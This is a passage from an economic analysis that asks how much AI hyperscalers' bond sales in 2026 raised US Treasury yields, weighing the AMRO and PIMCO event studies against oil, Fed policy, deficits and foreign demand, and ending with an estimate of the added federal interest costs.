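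A small effect per dollar borrowed can add up when borrowing is as large as the federal government's. Gimbel (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee that laws passed since 2015 had added about 49 percentage points of GDP to projected federal debt, and that this had raised long-term Treasury yields by about 97 basis points. That is about 2 basis points for each percentage point of GDP, the same rate the CBO uses. Five years of new hyperscaler bonds at $300 billion a year would total about a tenth of that added debt.

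## What Treasury yields did on days when hyperscalers announced bonds

Research on bond supply suggests that AI borrowing added around 5 basis points to the ten-year Treasury yield in 2026. That effect wouldn't be visible on a chart, because the yield often moves that much in a day. AMRO and PIMCO instead looked at how yields moved around individual bond announcements, and reached different conclusions.

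An event study compares how yields move on announcement days with how they move on other days. Suppose the ten-year Treasury yield rises by an average of 4 basis points on days when a hyperscaler announces a bond sale, and by 0.2 basis points on all other days. The estimated effect of an announcement is the difference, 3.8 basis points.

AI borrowing, federal debt and worries about inflation all grew in 2026, so yearly data can't show which of them moved yields. Daily data helps because the deficit hardly changes from one day to the next. If yields reliably rise more on days when hyperscalers announce bonds than on other days, the deals are probably part of the reason. Deal days also help separate the effect of selling bonds from the effect of building data centres, because investors usually know the spending plans already and the announcement is mostly news about financing.

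### AMRO's fourteen deals

The AMRO study, by the economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia, gives Yardeni's argument some support. From January 2023 to October 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on days when one of the five hyperscalers announced new bonds than on other days, as Newsroom America reported in November. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

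Lu and Xia left out four announcements, which left 14 deals. Two of the four were Microsoft bond exchanges, in which a company gives investors new bonds for old ones and so borrows little or nothing extra. The other two fell on the same days as major economic data releases, which could also have moved yields.

They also split the rise in two ways, into the real yield and breakeven inflation, and into the term premium and expected short-term rates.

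| Part of the yield | Extra rise on announcement days |
|---|---|
| Real yield | 3.1 basis points |
| Breakeven inflation | Not statistically significant |
| Term premium | 2.5 basis points |
| Expected short-term rates | Not statistically significant |

Lu and Xia think two mechanisms explain most of this. The extra supply of long-term debt raises the term premium, and the deals may raise real yields by reminding traders how much investment the AI boom needs. They found little evidence that the deals changed expectations about inflation or the Federal Reserve.

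The evidence is better for the first mechanism than for the second. A real yield includes compensation for interest-rate risk, so a higher term premium can raise it without any news about investment. If the deals had convinced investors that AI would strain the economy's savings, expected short-term rates should have risen too. Subtracting the rise in the term premium from the total rise leaves 1.3 basis points for expected short-term rates, which AMRO couldn't distinguish from zero. With so few deals, it also couldn't rule out a small rise.

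AMRO also checked settlement days, when investors pay for the bonds, usually a few days after the sale. Treasury yields hardly moved. If investors were short of cash and had to sell Treasuries at the last minute to pay Amazon, yields should have risen on those days. Yields seem to respond to news of the borrowing rather than to the payment itself, which is another reason to doubt that companies and the government draw on a fixed pool of money.

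A simple average of 14 deals gives a small deal from 2023 or 2024 the same weight as Amazon's sale in March 2026. That one sale raised $37 billion in dollars, as much as the hyperscalers' bond sales in 2023 and 2024 combined. Most of the borrowing also came late in the period, when yields were rising anyway. Between 10 March and the end of August 2026, the ten-year yield rose by about 60 basis points over roughly 120 trading days, or half a basis point a day. Deals in those months would therefore seem to raise yields by about half a basis point even if they had no effect. Correcting for this would lower the estimate slightly.

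### PIMCO's six surprises

If everyone knows that Meta will sell $25 billion of bonds on Tuesday, Treasury yields should adjust before Tuesday. An event study of Tuesday's yields will then miss the effect, however large it is. Lu and Xia accept that their estimate may be too low for this reason.

PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui tried to avoid the problem by looking only at deals that surprised investors. In a September report, which the Chinese news site 钛媒体 summarised, he identified six times over the previous year when an AI company's existing bonds fell abnormally around a new bond sale. A company's existing bonds should fall when it announces new ones only if investors hadn't expected it to borrow so much or so soon.

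These six deals should have been the most likely to disturb the Treasury market. Karoui looked at ordinary Treasury yields, the term premium and swap spreads, and found very little evidence that the surprises pushed Treasury yields up.

Karoui's choice of deals could lead him to underestimate the effect on Treasury yields. A company's existing bonds can also fall because investors think the new borrowing makes it riskier. Nervous investors tend to buy Treasuries, which lowers Treasury yields and could hide any upward pressure from the extra supply. And if Karoui measured the fall relative to Treasuries, he selected the deals in which the company's spread widened most. In the two-bond model, a given widening goes with a smaller rise in Treasury yields when investors see the bonds as poor substitutes. So he may have picked surprises that mainly raised the companies' borrowing costs rather than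 Treasury yields.

The result for swap spreads is probably the most informative of his three. If pension funds sell Treasuries to make room for Amazon's bonds, Treasuries should get cheaper relative to swaps. Swap spreads usually move much less in a day than yields do, so an effect of a couple of basis points would be easier to see. But the spread tests only whether investors sell Treasuries to buy the new bonds. If a deal makes investors want more compensation for all long-term interest-rate risk, Treasury yields and swap rates should rise together and the spread needn't change. AMRO's higher term premium could therefore be real even though swap spreads barely moved.

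### How much 14 days can show

The ten-year yield moves every day for reasons that have nothing to do with Meta or Amazon. Suppose these movements have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, so that the yield changes by less than 6 on about two days in three. (This is a round figure for illustration, but a realistic one for recent years.) Averaging over several days cancels out some of the noise:

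noise in the average = daily noise ÷ √(number of deals)

The standard error is 6 ÷ √14, or 1.6 basis points, for AMRO's 14 deals and 6 ÷ √6, or 2.4 basis points, for PIMCO's six. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, roughly ±3.1 basis points for AMRO and ±4.8 for PIMCO, if PIMCO also used single days.

AMRO's average of 3.8 basis points is larger than its margin of error, so it would count as statistically significant, but the true effect could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.9 basis points. The result would stop being significant if the daily noise were above about 7 basis points. Its significance could also depend on a single day. If the yield happened to jump by 15 basis points on one of the 14 days, leaving out that day would lower the average to 2.9, which is below the new margin of error of 3.3.

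PIMCO's sample is too small to rule out AMRO's estimate. If surprise deals did raise the ten-year yield by 3.8 basis points, a study of six such deals would find a significant effect only about one time in three. A study that small would usually find "scant evidence" of an effect on yields whether or not there was one.

The two results are still somewhat hard to reconcile. If all six of PIMCO's deals were also in AMRO's sample, and Treasury yields didn't move on those days, the other eight deals would have to average almost 6.7 basis points for the whole sample to average 3.8. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance only about one time in 25. It would also be strange for the surprising deals to have no effect and the expected ones to have a large one. But the samples may overlap only partly, since PIMCO studied AI companies generally while AMRO studied five hyperscalers,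 and "very little evidence" doesn't have to mean an average of zero.

Research on bond supply gives another reason to suspect that 3.8 basis points is too high. In that research, extra supply worth 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 3 to 10 basis points. A $25 billion hyperscaler deal supplies about $30 billion of ten-year equivalents, or just under 0.1% of GDP, so it should raise the yield by 0.3 to 0.9 basis points. That barely overlaps with the bottom of AMRO's range.

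Statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large. If the true effect is 0.9 basis points and the margin of error is 3.1, an average has to be more than three times the true effect to be significant. AMRO may well be right about the direction of the effect but have overstated its size.

### Why deal days aren't random

Companies choose which day to sell bonds, usually that same morning, after seeing how markets are doing. The noise would matter less if the days were random.

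Companies choose when to sell bonds, which could bias the estimate in either direction. If Treasury yields drop overnight, a finance chief may decide to borrow before they rise again. The day's total change then includes the overnight fall, so the deal seems to push yields up less than it did. But companies also like to sell bonds when investors are optimistic and shares are rising. On such days investors often move out of safe assets, and Treasury yields tend to rise even without a bond sale, which makes the deal's effect look larger than it was.

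Companies also avoid selling bonds on days when the Federal Reserve announces a decision or the government publishes inflation figures. AMRO dropped the two deals that coincided with major data, but a fair comparison would also drop the data days from the "other days". If several inflation reports in the period moved yields sharply, the average for other days partly reflects those moves. The best comparison for a deal day is a quiet day on which a company could have sold bonds but didn't.

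Hyperscalers tend to sell bonds soon after reporting quarterly results, as do many other companies, because their accounts are up to date and investors are receptive. A day with a large Amazon deal may therefore also include $20 billion or $30 billion of bonds from banks, drug makers and utilities. AMRO's figure could reflect the effect of all the corporate bonds sold that day, not just the hyperscalers'.

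It is also unclear how much investors know beforehand. Banks publish forecasts of hyperscaler borrowing, and their traders may hear that a sale is coming. But *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that credit strategists described AI issuance as "poorly telegraphed", and PIMCO found six deals in a year that investors hadn't fully priced in. So if Treasury yields don't rise on announcement days, anticipation probably doesn't explain why. It better explains differences between deals, since announcements may range from a large surprise to almost no news.

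Hedging can also move Treasury yields on the day of an announcement. Some buyers of the new bonds short Treasuries, which pushes yields up, while banks that shorted Treasuries to hedge for the borrower buy them back, which pushes yields down. A study that uses closing yields includes whatever net effect of these trades remains at the end of the day.

### What two banks said about single deals

Banks' estimates for individual days tend to be larger than AMRO's average. Deutsche Bank's analysts thought record corporate bond sales in March explained part of a 6-basis-point rise in the ten-year yield. Bank of America estimated that Amazon's $25 billion sale in July had an effect of 8 basis points.

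The March bond sales totaled more than $65 billion in one day, beating the record of $52 billion set in 2013, according to Fortune's *US debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds*. Even if all $65 billion had carried as much interest-rate risk per dollar as hyperscaler bonds, research on bond supply would predict a rise in yields of only 0.7 to 2.5 basis points. That is compatible with Deutsche Bank's view, since "part of" 6 basis points could mean one or two. But Advisor Perspectives notes that yields around the world had been climbing since late February, and the war with Iran could also have moved them.

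Bank of America's figure is harder to accept as a lasting effect because it is more than eight times the top of the range that bond-supply research gives for a deal of that size. The size of Amazon's sale did surprise the market, and that can move Treasury yields more than the deal's size would suggest if it makes investors expect more deals. But with daily noise of 6 basis points, yields rise or fall by 8 or more on nearly one day in five anyway.

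The published estimates are also likely to come from the days when the effect looked largest. Analysts look for an explanation when yields have jumped, and a giant bond sale is an obvious one. If Amazon sells $25 billion of bonds and Treasury yields fall, few people will write a note saying that the sale had little effect.

### Why 14 times 3.8 isn't 53

AMRO doesn't claim that AI borrowing caused nearly all of the ten-year yield's rise of about 60 basis points between March and August. Multiplying its 3.8 basis points by its 14 deals gives 53, which would suggest that conclusion, but there are several things wrong with this reasoning.

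Some of the hyperscalers' largest bond sales, including Meta's in October 2025 and Oracle's in early 2026, took place before yields began to rise, so they can't explain how yields moved between March and August. Multiplying the estimate for one deal also multiplies its margin of error. If that margin is 3.1 basis points, the margin on the total is about 44, so the same reasoning allows a total effect anywhere from 9 to 97 basis points.

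More importantly, the sum assumes every increase is permanent. Lu and Xia say the effect of any one deal is modest, and cite research by the Bank for International Settlements suggesting it is short-lived. Suppose each deal raises the yield by 3.8 basis points, half of the remaining effect disappears every week, and a hyperscaler sells bonds every four weeks. By the next sale, only about 0.2 basis points of that increase are left. The yield would never be more than about 4 basis points higher than without the deals, however many there were.

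Even permanent effects wouldn't simply add up, because a day without a deal is news too. Suppose investors think there is a 5% chance of a bond sale on any given day, and that a sale would leave the yield 4 basis points higher than no sale. They will already have priced in the average:

| | Number of days in 100 | Change in yield each day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale announced | 5 | +3.8 basis points | +19 basis points |
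| No sale | 95 | −0.2 basis points | −19 basis points |

Investors expected exactly this number of sales, so the yield ends where it started. An event study would correctly show a difference of 4 basis points between the two kinds of day. Adding up only the five sale days would suggest that the companies had raised yields by 19 basis points, but the small falls on all the other days cancel that out. Yields rise overall only if the companies borrow more than investors expected. They did in 2026, since the banks had to keep raising their forecasts, but the relevant measure is then the increase in expected borrowing, not the number of announcements.

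If extra ten-year equivalents worth 1% of GDP raise yields by 10 basis points, which is near the top of the range in earlier research, a permanent rise of 3.8 basis points would require roughly $120 billion of them, or about $100 billion of hyperscaler bonds. Investors would therefore have to conclude from a typical $25 billion deal that another $75 billion was coming that they hadn't already expected. This could happen once or twice, perhaps when Meta's record sale showed that companies with plenty of cash were willing to borrow. If it happened fourteen times, the unexpected borrowing would total about $1.4 trillion, or nearly five years' worth at the $300 billion a year that forecasters expect.

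Adding up yield changes in the same way around AI model releases gives a fall of 1.5 percentage points, which Björkegren called a puzzle. Anyone who accepts the 53-basis-point total for bond deals should also be able to explain why model releases lowered yields by almost three times as much.

### Finding out whether the moves last

Checking whether a rise lasts means following yields for longer after each deal, which adds noise because more unrelated news arrives. If daily changes are independent, the noise increases with the square root of the number of days. The table uses the same 6 basis points of daily noise as before.

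| Days after the announcement | Margin of error, 14 deals | Margin of error, 6 deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 basis points | 4.8 basis points |
| 5 | 7.0 basis points | 10.7 basis points |
| 20 | 14.1 basis points | 21.5 basis points |

After a month of trading, an effect of 3.8 basis points would be too small to detect, because the margin of error would be 14 basis points. Reducing the margin to 3.8 would take about 190 deals, far more than the hyperscalers have made. Researchers could remove some of the noise by subtracting the part of each move that Treasuries shared with, for example, German government bonds. If the shared part accounted for half of the variance, they would need about 95 deals. But subtracting it would also remove any effect that AI borrowing has on yields worldwide.

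Measuring yields over minutes instead of weeks would at least settle whether the first reaction is real. Researchers could use half-hour windows around bond deals, as Bi and colleagues did for Treasury auction announcements. If yields were equally volatile throughout an eight-hour trading day, the noise in half an hour would be only 1.5 basis points, and the margin of error for 14 deals would fall to about 0.8 basis points. Hardly any other news would fall within the window. The main difficulty is that investors learn about a corporate deal in stages, since a company may announce it in the morning and increase its size in the afternoon.

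With so few deals to study, comparing them with each other may be the best way to learn more. If the supply of AI companies' bonds moves Treasury yields, a deal that exceeds banks' forecasts by $10 billion should have a larger effect than one that matches them, and a sale heavy in thirty-year bonds should move the thirty-year yield more than the five-year one. Large bond sales that fund ordinary takeovers would be a useful control. A $25 billion sale by a drug company gives investors a similar amount of interest-rate risk to Amazon's sale, but no news about AI. If Treasury yields rise as much after the drug company's sale as after Amazon's, the cause is probably the supply of bonds. If they rise only after Amazon's, investors may be reacting to what they learn from the deal about AI investment.

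## What else pushed Treasury yields up in 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 135 basis points between late February and early October 2026. According to bond-supply research, that is far more than the hyperscalers' borrowing could have added, so most of the rise must have had other causes. The timing of the rise and the maturities at which it was largest help narrow them down.

### The year's path

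Treasury yields fell between New Year and 27 February 2026, even though Oracle had sold $25 billion of bonds by then. The ten-year yield dropped by 19 basis points to 3.96%, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026), and the thirty-year yield dropped by 20 basis points to 4.63%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Neither yield has been as low since 27 February, the last trading day before the war with Iran.

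On 9 April the government paid 4.876% at an auction of thirty-year bonds, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). In early May the ten-year yield slipped to 4.35% while investors waited for Iran to answer an American peace proposal, as Trading Economics' *US 10Y Bond Yield Hits 12-week Low* (2026) reported. A sell-off that month took the thirty-year yield to its highest since 2007. The thirty-year yield eased at the end of May, but on 23 July the ten-year yield passed 4.7% for the first time in a year and a half.

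The thirty-year yield reached 5.31% on 17 August, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. It fell to 5.19% on 19 August, when the Treasury announced larger buybacks, and rose to 5.27% two days later.

Yields kept climbing after August. The Fed raised its policy rate in September, and on the 29th the thirty-year yield passed 5.61%, its highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). The ten-year and thirty-year yields both reached their highs for the year on 5 October. They fell for much of November, then rose again, and the ten-year yield closed at 5.07% on 3 December. The next day the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of 92,000 (RYT9's *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย*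 (2026)). Yields fell by 6 to 9 basis points that morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国国债收益率延续跌势，各期限债券日内下跌6至9个基点* (2026), leaving the ten-year yield at about 5%.

| Date | Ten-year yield | Thirty-year yield | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4.15% | 4.83% | 68 basis points |
| 27 February | 3.96% | 4.63% | 67 |
| 5 October | 5.31% | 5.66% | 35 |
| 23 November | 4.92% | 5.29% | 37 |
| 3 December | 5.07% | 5.42% | 34 |

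The November figures are Federal Reserve data reported in EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.20 point over the week* (2026). The others are market closing prices, which matched the Fed data to within a basis point on 23 November.

The last column doesn't fit Yardeni's argument well. Hyperscalers sell an unusually large share of their bonds at thirty-year maturities, so if those sales were the main cause of the rise in yields, the thirty-year yield should have risen at least as much as the ten-year. Instead, the gap between the two halved. The sales may still have kept the gap from narrowing further, but something else had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Expected Fed rate rises are the obvious candidate, because they usually move ten-year yields more than thirty-year ones.

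### Oil, inflation and the Federal Reserve

Oil is a plausible cause, because yields started rising when the war began. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $95.75 a barrel on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). Expensive oil pushes up other prices, and investors who expect more inflation want higher yields to compensate. If expected inflation were the whole explanation, yields on ordinary Treasuries should have risen more than yields on inflation-protected ones.

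They didn't. This is how the two compared on 3 December, from figures in 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026):

| Maturity | Ordinary yield | Real yield | Breakeven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.86% | 2.81% | 2.05% |
| 10 years | 5.07% | 2.93% | 2.14% |
| 30 years | 5.42% | 3.31% | 2.11% |

A breakeven rate of about 2.1% does not suggest panic about inflation. Expected inflation over thirty years, as measured by the breakeven rate, has also fallen slightly since the war began. The thirty-year real yield averaged 2.52% in February, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and by 3 December it had risen 79 basis points. The ordinary thirty-year yield had risen 78 basis points from its low on 27 February, and less than that from its February average.

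Jonathan Hill of Barclays described the same pattern to Reuters after the May sell-off. He said long-term inflation expectations rise sharply in a typical inflation scare, but this time they stayed contained while real yields rose. He thought this fitted an AI investment boom, which could later hold down inflation by raising productivity.

Low breakevens rule out the simplest version of the oil explanation, but oil may still have raised yields through the Fed. If oil pushes up inflation and investors are confident that the Fed will raise rates until inflation comes down, they will expect higher short-term rates, both nominal and real, but have no reason to expect much inflation over ten or thirty years.

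On 1 December, investors had fully priced in a quarter-point Fed rate rise for the 9th, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). EconoTimes reported that traders expected at least three rises by the end of 2027. RYT9 says analysts still expected the December rise after the poor jobs figures.

The effect on a ten-year yield depends on how long investors expect the higher rates to last. Three quarter-point rises would add about 75 basis points if the Fed never reversed them, but less than 20 if it reversed them after two years. If an oil shock were the only cause, investors would normally expect something closer to the second case.

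### Deficits, foreign buyers and doubts about policy

Many people who play down AI's role blame the rise in yields mainly on the federal deficit. TwentyFour Asset Management points out that US government debt, including what the government owes its own agencies, has passed $40 trillion, and it sees no credible plan to bring borrowing down.

The research that predicts a small effect from AI debt also implies a fairly small effect from the deficit. The CBO's estimate is that borrowing 1% of GDP adds 2 basis points to long-term yields, and the top of Laubach's range is 4. A year's deficit of $2 trillion, or 6.3% of GDP, should therefore add 13 to 25 basis points. That is a little over three times what the same studies imply for AI debt, but still a small part of the 2026 rise. Investors must also have expected a deficit of roughly this size before the year began, so much of the effect should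 already have been in yields in January. The deficit is a better explanation for why yields are high than for why they rose so much after February.

Government borrowing could have pushed yields up more if something had made investors less willing to tolerate it. Hill mentions one possibility, a loop in which higher yields raise the government's interest bill, which leads to more borrowing and still higher yields.

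Foreign demand for Treasuries has weakened too. Axios reported that central banks are increasingly reluctant to buy them, and Choe and Rugaber (2026), writing for the Associated Press, point to competition from higher-yielding bonds overseas. TwentyFour is most concerned about Japanese investors, who used to buy long Treasuries almost regardless of price and can now get decent yields at home.

The cost of currency hedging makes this worse. Suppose, in round numbers, that a Japanese insurer buys a Treasury that yields 5% and pays 3% a year to protect itself against a fall in the dollar. It keeps 2%, so it would earn more from a Japanese government bond that yields 3%. The hedge costs roughly the gap between American and Japanese short-term rates, so when the Fed raises rates, Treasuries become less attractive to this buyer unless their yields rise too.

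In late September, Michael Cloherty of CIBC Capital Markets told The Straits Times that thirty-year Treasuries looked cheap by historical standards, but that he had waited more than a month for big bargain hunters who still hadn't appeared. This is some evidence that buyers were missing, but it doesn't show why. They may have bought technology bonds instead, or they may have expected Treasury prices to keep falling, as prices did for another week.

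Doubts about policy are the hardest of these causes to measure. TwentyFour thinks the term premium rose because investors lost confidence in the Fed's willingness to fight inflation, and Axios also lists worries about the Fed's credibility. But this explanation conflicts with the previous one, because investors can't expect the Fed both to keep raising rates and to tolerate high inflation. If doubts about the Fed had been a major cause, breakevens should have risen, since they include any extra compensation investors want for inflation risk, but by December they were close to 2%. The doubts may have mattered in August and faded after the Fed raised rates in September.

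### Yields in other rich countries

Government borrowing costs were rising across most of the G7. *What Are We Watching Now?* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were at their highest in more than a decade. By 27 November, British ten-year bonds yielded 5.20% and German ones 3.28%, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

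Foreign yields can pull up American ones, because an investor who can get 5.2% on British government bonds may want a higher yield on Treasuries. The foreign yields could themselves have risen because of large deficits, worldwide demand for capital, oil prices that were high for Europe as well, or the rate rise that investors expected from the European Central Bank in December.

The rise in yields abroad counts against any purely American cause, such as doubts about the Fed or a shift by US pension funds from Treasuries to Amazon bonds. Those might explain part of the rise in Treasury yields, but they are unlikely to explain much of the rise in German yields.

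The causes should affect different parts of the yield:

| Cause | Expected inflation | Expected short-term rates | Term premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive oil | Up | Up if the Fed responds | Up if inflation becomes harder to predict |
| Expected Fed rate rises | Flat or down | Up | Little change |
| Federal deficit | Little change | Up slightly | Up |
| Weaker foreign buying | Little change | Little change | Up |
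| Doubts about policy | Up | Unclear | Up |
| Higher yields abroad | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Up |
| AI bond sales | Little change | Little change | Up |
| AI investment | Little change | Up | Little change |

Five or six of these causes could raise the term premium, so a higher premium alone wouldn't show that AI bonds were responsible. A small rise is more informative because it limits how large the combined effect of those causes can have been.

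### PIMCO's breakdown of the spring

PIMCO calculated such a limit for the first three months of the war. The ten-year yield rose by about 51 basis points from 27 February to late May. Of these, 38 came from higher expected short-term rates and only 13 from the term premium. PIMCO concluded that investors had mainly changed their minds about the Fed and that people were overstating AI's role.

If the split is right, AI bonds added at most about 13 basis points in those months, unless something else was lowering the premium. Those 13 basis points also include the effects of the deficit and foreign buyers. The guess of around 5 basis points for the year is well below that limit.

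AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the 38 basis points from expected rates. For expected rates to add that much to a ten-year yield, investors must expect short-term rates to be, for example, one percentage point higher for nearly four years, which is a long time for the Fed to be fighting one oil shock. Some investors may also have decided that the neutral rate is higher. Chip Hughey of Truist Wealth, quoted in Metrobank's *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate*, says that if the neutral rate has risen, AI investment and government debt are the likely causes. PIMCO's split is therefore good evidence against a large effect from AI bond sales, but it can't separate the effect of AI investment from that of Fed policy.

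The split also depends on a statistical model, in this case one by Christensen and Rudebusch. A model of this type estimates expected short-term rates from the way rates have behaved in the past. A lot turns on how quickly the model expects a rise in short-term rates to fade. Suppose short-term rates go up by one percentage point and the ten-year yield goes up by 51 basis points:

| Time for half of the rise to fade | Expected rates | Term premium |
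|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 basis points | 37 basis points |
| 3 years | 39 | 12 |
| 5 years | 54 | −3 |

The middle row resembles PIMCO's result, although the one-point rise is invented. Most of the same move would be attributed to the term premium in a model where rates fall back quickly, while the premium would have dropped in a model where they fall back slowly. Economists can't estimate this speed precisely because even several decades of data contain only a handful of big rises and falls in interest rates. Some models also use surveys of forecasters, but bond buyers may expect a different path for rates.

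### June to August

PIMCO's breakdown ended before the summer, when the hyperscalers' borrowing increased and commentators began to blame it for rising yields. The ten-year yield rose by about another 28 basis points from late May to the end of August, to 4.75%.

Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) argued in July that investors were demanding a bigger reward, called the term premium, for lending over long periods. Its main evidence was that the thirty-year real yield had reached 2.97%, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced the security in 2010, while a market measure of expected inflation was below its May peak. This makes a higher term premium plausible, but a real yield also includes expected real short-term rates, which could have risen instead.

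A rough check is possible without a model. The ten-year yield minus the three-month yield equals the term premium plus however much investors expect short-term rates to rise, on average, from where they are now. FRED's *10-Year Treasury Constant Maturity Minus 3-Month Treasury Constant Maturity* gives the monthly averages:

| Month | Ten-year minus three-month yield |
|---|---|
| May | 0.79 percentage points |
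| June | 0.66 |
| July | 0.73 |
| August | 0.80 |
| September | 0.90 |

From June to August the gap widened by 14 basis points. If that was all term premium, the premium accounted for about half of the summer's rise, compared with a quarter of the spring's. But some of the widening probably came from expected rate rises, since investors could see that the Fed might act. Measured from May, the gap widened by only 1 basis point, and higher short-term rates would account for nearly the whole summer rise.

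The premium may well have mattered more in the summer than in the spring, as TwentyFour thought, but the evidence is thin. The estimates LPL Research cites for late August don't show whether it did, because they are levels, and subtracting one model's level from another's would mostly measure how much the models disagree.

### What the thirty-year yield adds

Comparing the thirty-year yield with the ten-year yield is another way to split the rise. If investors expect the Fed to keep rates higher for some part of the next ten years and then bring them back down, the change falls within the first third of a thirty-year bond's life. The early years count for more than the late ones, because a dollar of interest next year is worth more today than a dollar in 2055. At a yield of about 5%, the thirty-year yield should therefore rise by about half as much as the ten-year yield.

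A lasting change, such as a higher neutral rate or term premium, should move the two yields by more similar amounts. Between 27 February and 3 December, the ten-year yield rose by 111 basis points and the thirty-year by 78. If lasting changes moved both equally:

temporary part + lasting part = 111

½ × temporary part + lasting part = 78

The temporary part is then 66 basis points and the lasting part 45. This split is crude because a term premium doesn't have to rise equally at all maturities. If bond supply affects thirty-year yields most, as Greenwood and Vayanos found, the lasting part of the ten-year rise was smaller than 45 basis points.

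The result broadly agrees with PIMCO's view that expectations about the Fed explain more than half of the rise. But a temporary tightening that added 66 basis points to the ten-year yield would have added only 33 to the thirty-year yield, which rose by more than twice that. Oil and the Fed therefore don't fully explain the rise, especially for the long bonds at the centre of Yardeni's argument. The combined effect of the deficit, foreign buyers, AI bonds and AI investment is limited to the part that remains unexplained.

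### How much is left for AI

Most people who blame AI borrowing don't estimate how much it raised yields. Bank of America's estimate of 8 basis points and Deutsche Bank's estimate of a share of a 6-basis-point move each covered a single day. Reuters reported in June that analysts thought the AI build-out was "partly behind" the May sell-off, but added that Fed policy, inflation, deficits and global demand for safe assets still mattered more. TwentyFour, which believes hyperscaler bonds compete directly with Treasuries, says they add to the pressure on long yields but aren't its source.

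Predictions from bond-supply research can give a rough sense of how much of the rise in yields may have come from AI companies' borrowing. The table compares three of these predictions with the rise in the ten-year yield since 27 February.

| Effect of AI debt on the ten-year yield | Share of the rise to end of August (79 basis points) | Share of the rise to 5 October (135 basis points) |
|---|---|---|
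| 5 basis points (best guess) | 6% | 4% |
| 12 basis points (top of the main range) | 15% | 9% |
| 22 basis points (with more borrowing and swaps) | 28% | 16% |

A wider definition of AI debt doesn't change this much. Pound Sterling Live quotes an estimate of $489 billion of AI-related debt supply so far in 2026, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. If all of this year's debt had the same mix of maturities as the hyperscalers' dollar bonds, the predicted effect would be between 5 and 19 basis points. AI borrowing's share of the rise in yields would be larger if investors had also started to price in several more years of heavy borrowing. It would also be larger if the rise were measured from New Year, because the ten-year yield was 19 basis points higher then than on the eve of the war and so has risen less since.

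The timing of the rise adds little support to the idea that AI bonds pushed yields up. Yields rose fastest between the end of August and 5 October, when the ten-year yield went up by 56 basis points. The hyperscalers seem to have sold hardly any dollar bonds in September, because their sales to the end of August were already close to AMRO's total for the first nine months. The Straits Times blamed the late-September sell-off on inflation and heavy corporate debt supply, but most of that supply must have come from other borrowers. Investors could have been reacting to hyperscaler bonds they expected later, but it is hard to see why they would react more strongly then than when the bonds were actually on sale.

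In early October, yields rose despite a weak jobs report (Duprey 2026, *Global Bond Selloff Pushes U.S. Treasury Yields to 24-Year Highs*), which suggests that the Fed was not the only influence on them. Weak hiring should lower yields by making investors expect fewer rate rises, so the term premium or yields abroad probably pushed them up. In December, by contrast, weak jobs figures lowered yields, as they usually do.

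Yulia Alekseeva, one of two fund managers whom Axios interviewed, described competition between corporate bonds and long-dated Treasuries. That competition is probably real, but if it had been a leading cause, the gap between thirty-year and ten-year yields should have widened, and instead it halved. The other manager, Tony Rodriguez, said greater demand for capital was raising rates "for everybody globally". His claim fits the data better, because real yields rose in several countries and expected inflation didn't. But tighter central banks and large deficits could have produced the same rise, and yields alone can't show how much of it came from data centres.

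## The effect on the federal budget, the Treasury's response and the limits on AI borrowing

A rise in yields costs the government nothing on fixed-rate debt it has already sold. The cost builds up as the Treasury replaces old debt and borrows to cover new deficits:

added interest per year = rise in yield × debt sold since the rise

The national debt was about $39.8 trillion in early August 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). The government owes nearly $8 trillion of that to its own agencies, and interest on that part only moves money between federal accounts. Outside investors hold the other $32.1 trillion, which is the part that matters for how higher yields affect the federal budget.

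Much of the federal debt comes due quickly. The Treasury refinanced $9.1 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to *Federal Debt Management* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. k4i's *The Bill Trap*, an online article that draws on GAO's figures, estimates $9.7 trillion for fiscal 2026. Including the borrowing to cover a $1.9 trillion deficit, about $11.6 trillion of debt gets a new interest rate within a year. If all rates rise by 5 basis points, the government pays an extra $5.8 billion a year.

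But more than half of that $11.6 trillion is bills, whose rates mostly follow the Federal Reserve's. If AI companies raise yields by leaving investors with more long-term debt, bill rates should hardly change. The Treasury sells about $4.8 trillion of notes and bonds a year, so if only their yields rose by 5 basis points, the cost would be about $2.4 billion after one year.

After ten years the Treasury will have refinanced nearly all of its current debt except the long bonds. According to k4i, bonds make up 17% of the debt, or roughly $5.5 trillion. The CBO expects debt of about 120% of GDP in 2036, or around $55 trillion, so some $50 trillion would carry the higher rates.

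| Lasting rise in yields | Extra interest per year, after one year | Extra interest per year, after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points, all debt | $6 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 basis points, notes and bonds only | $2 billion | $19 billion |
| 10 basis points, all debt | $12 billion | $50 billion |
| 10 basis points, notes and bonds only | $5 billion | $38 billion |

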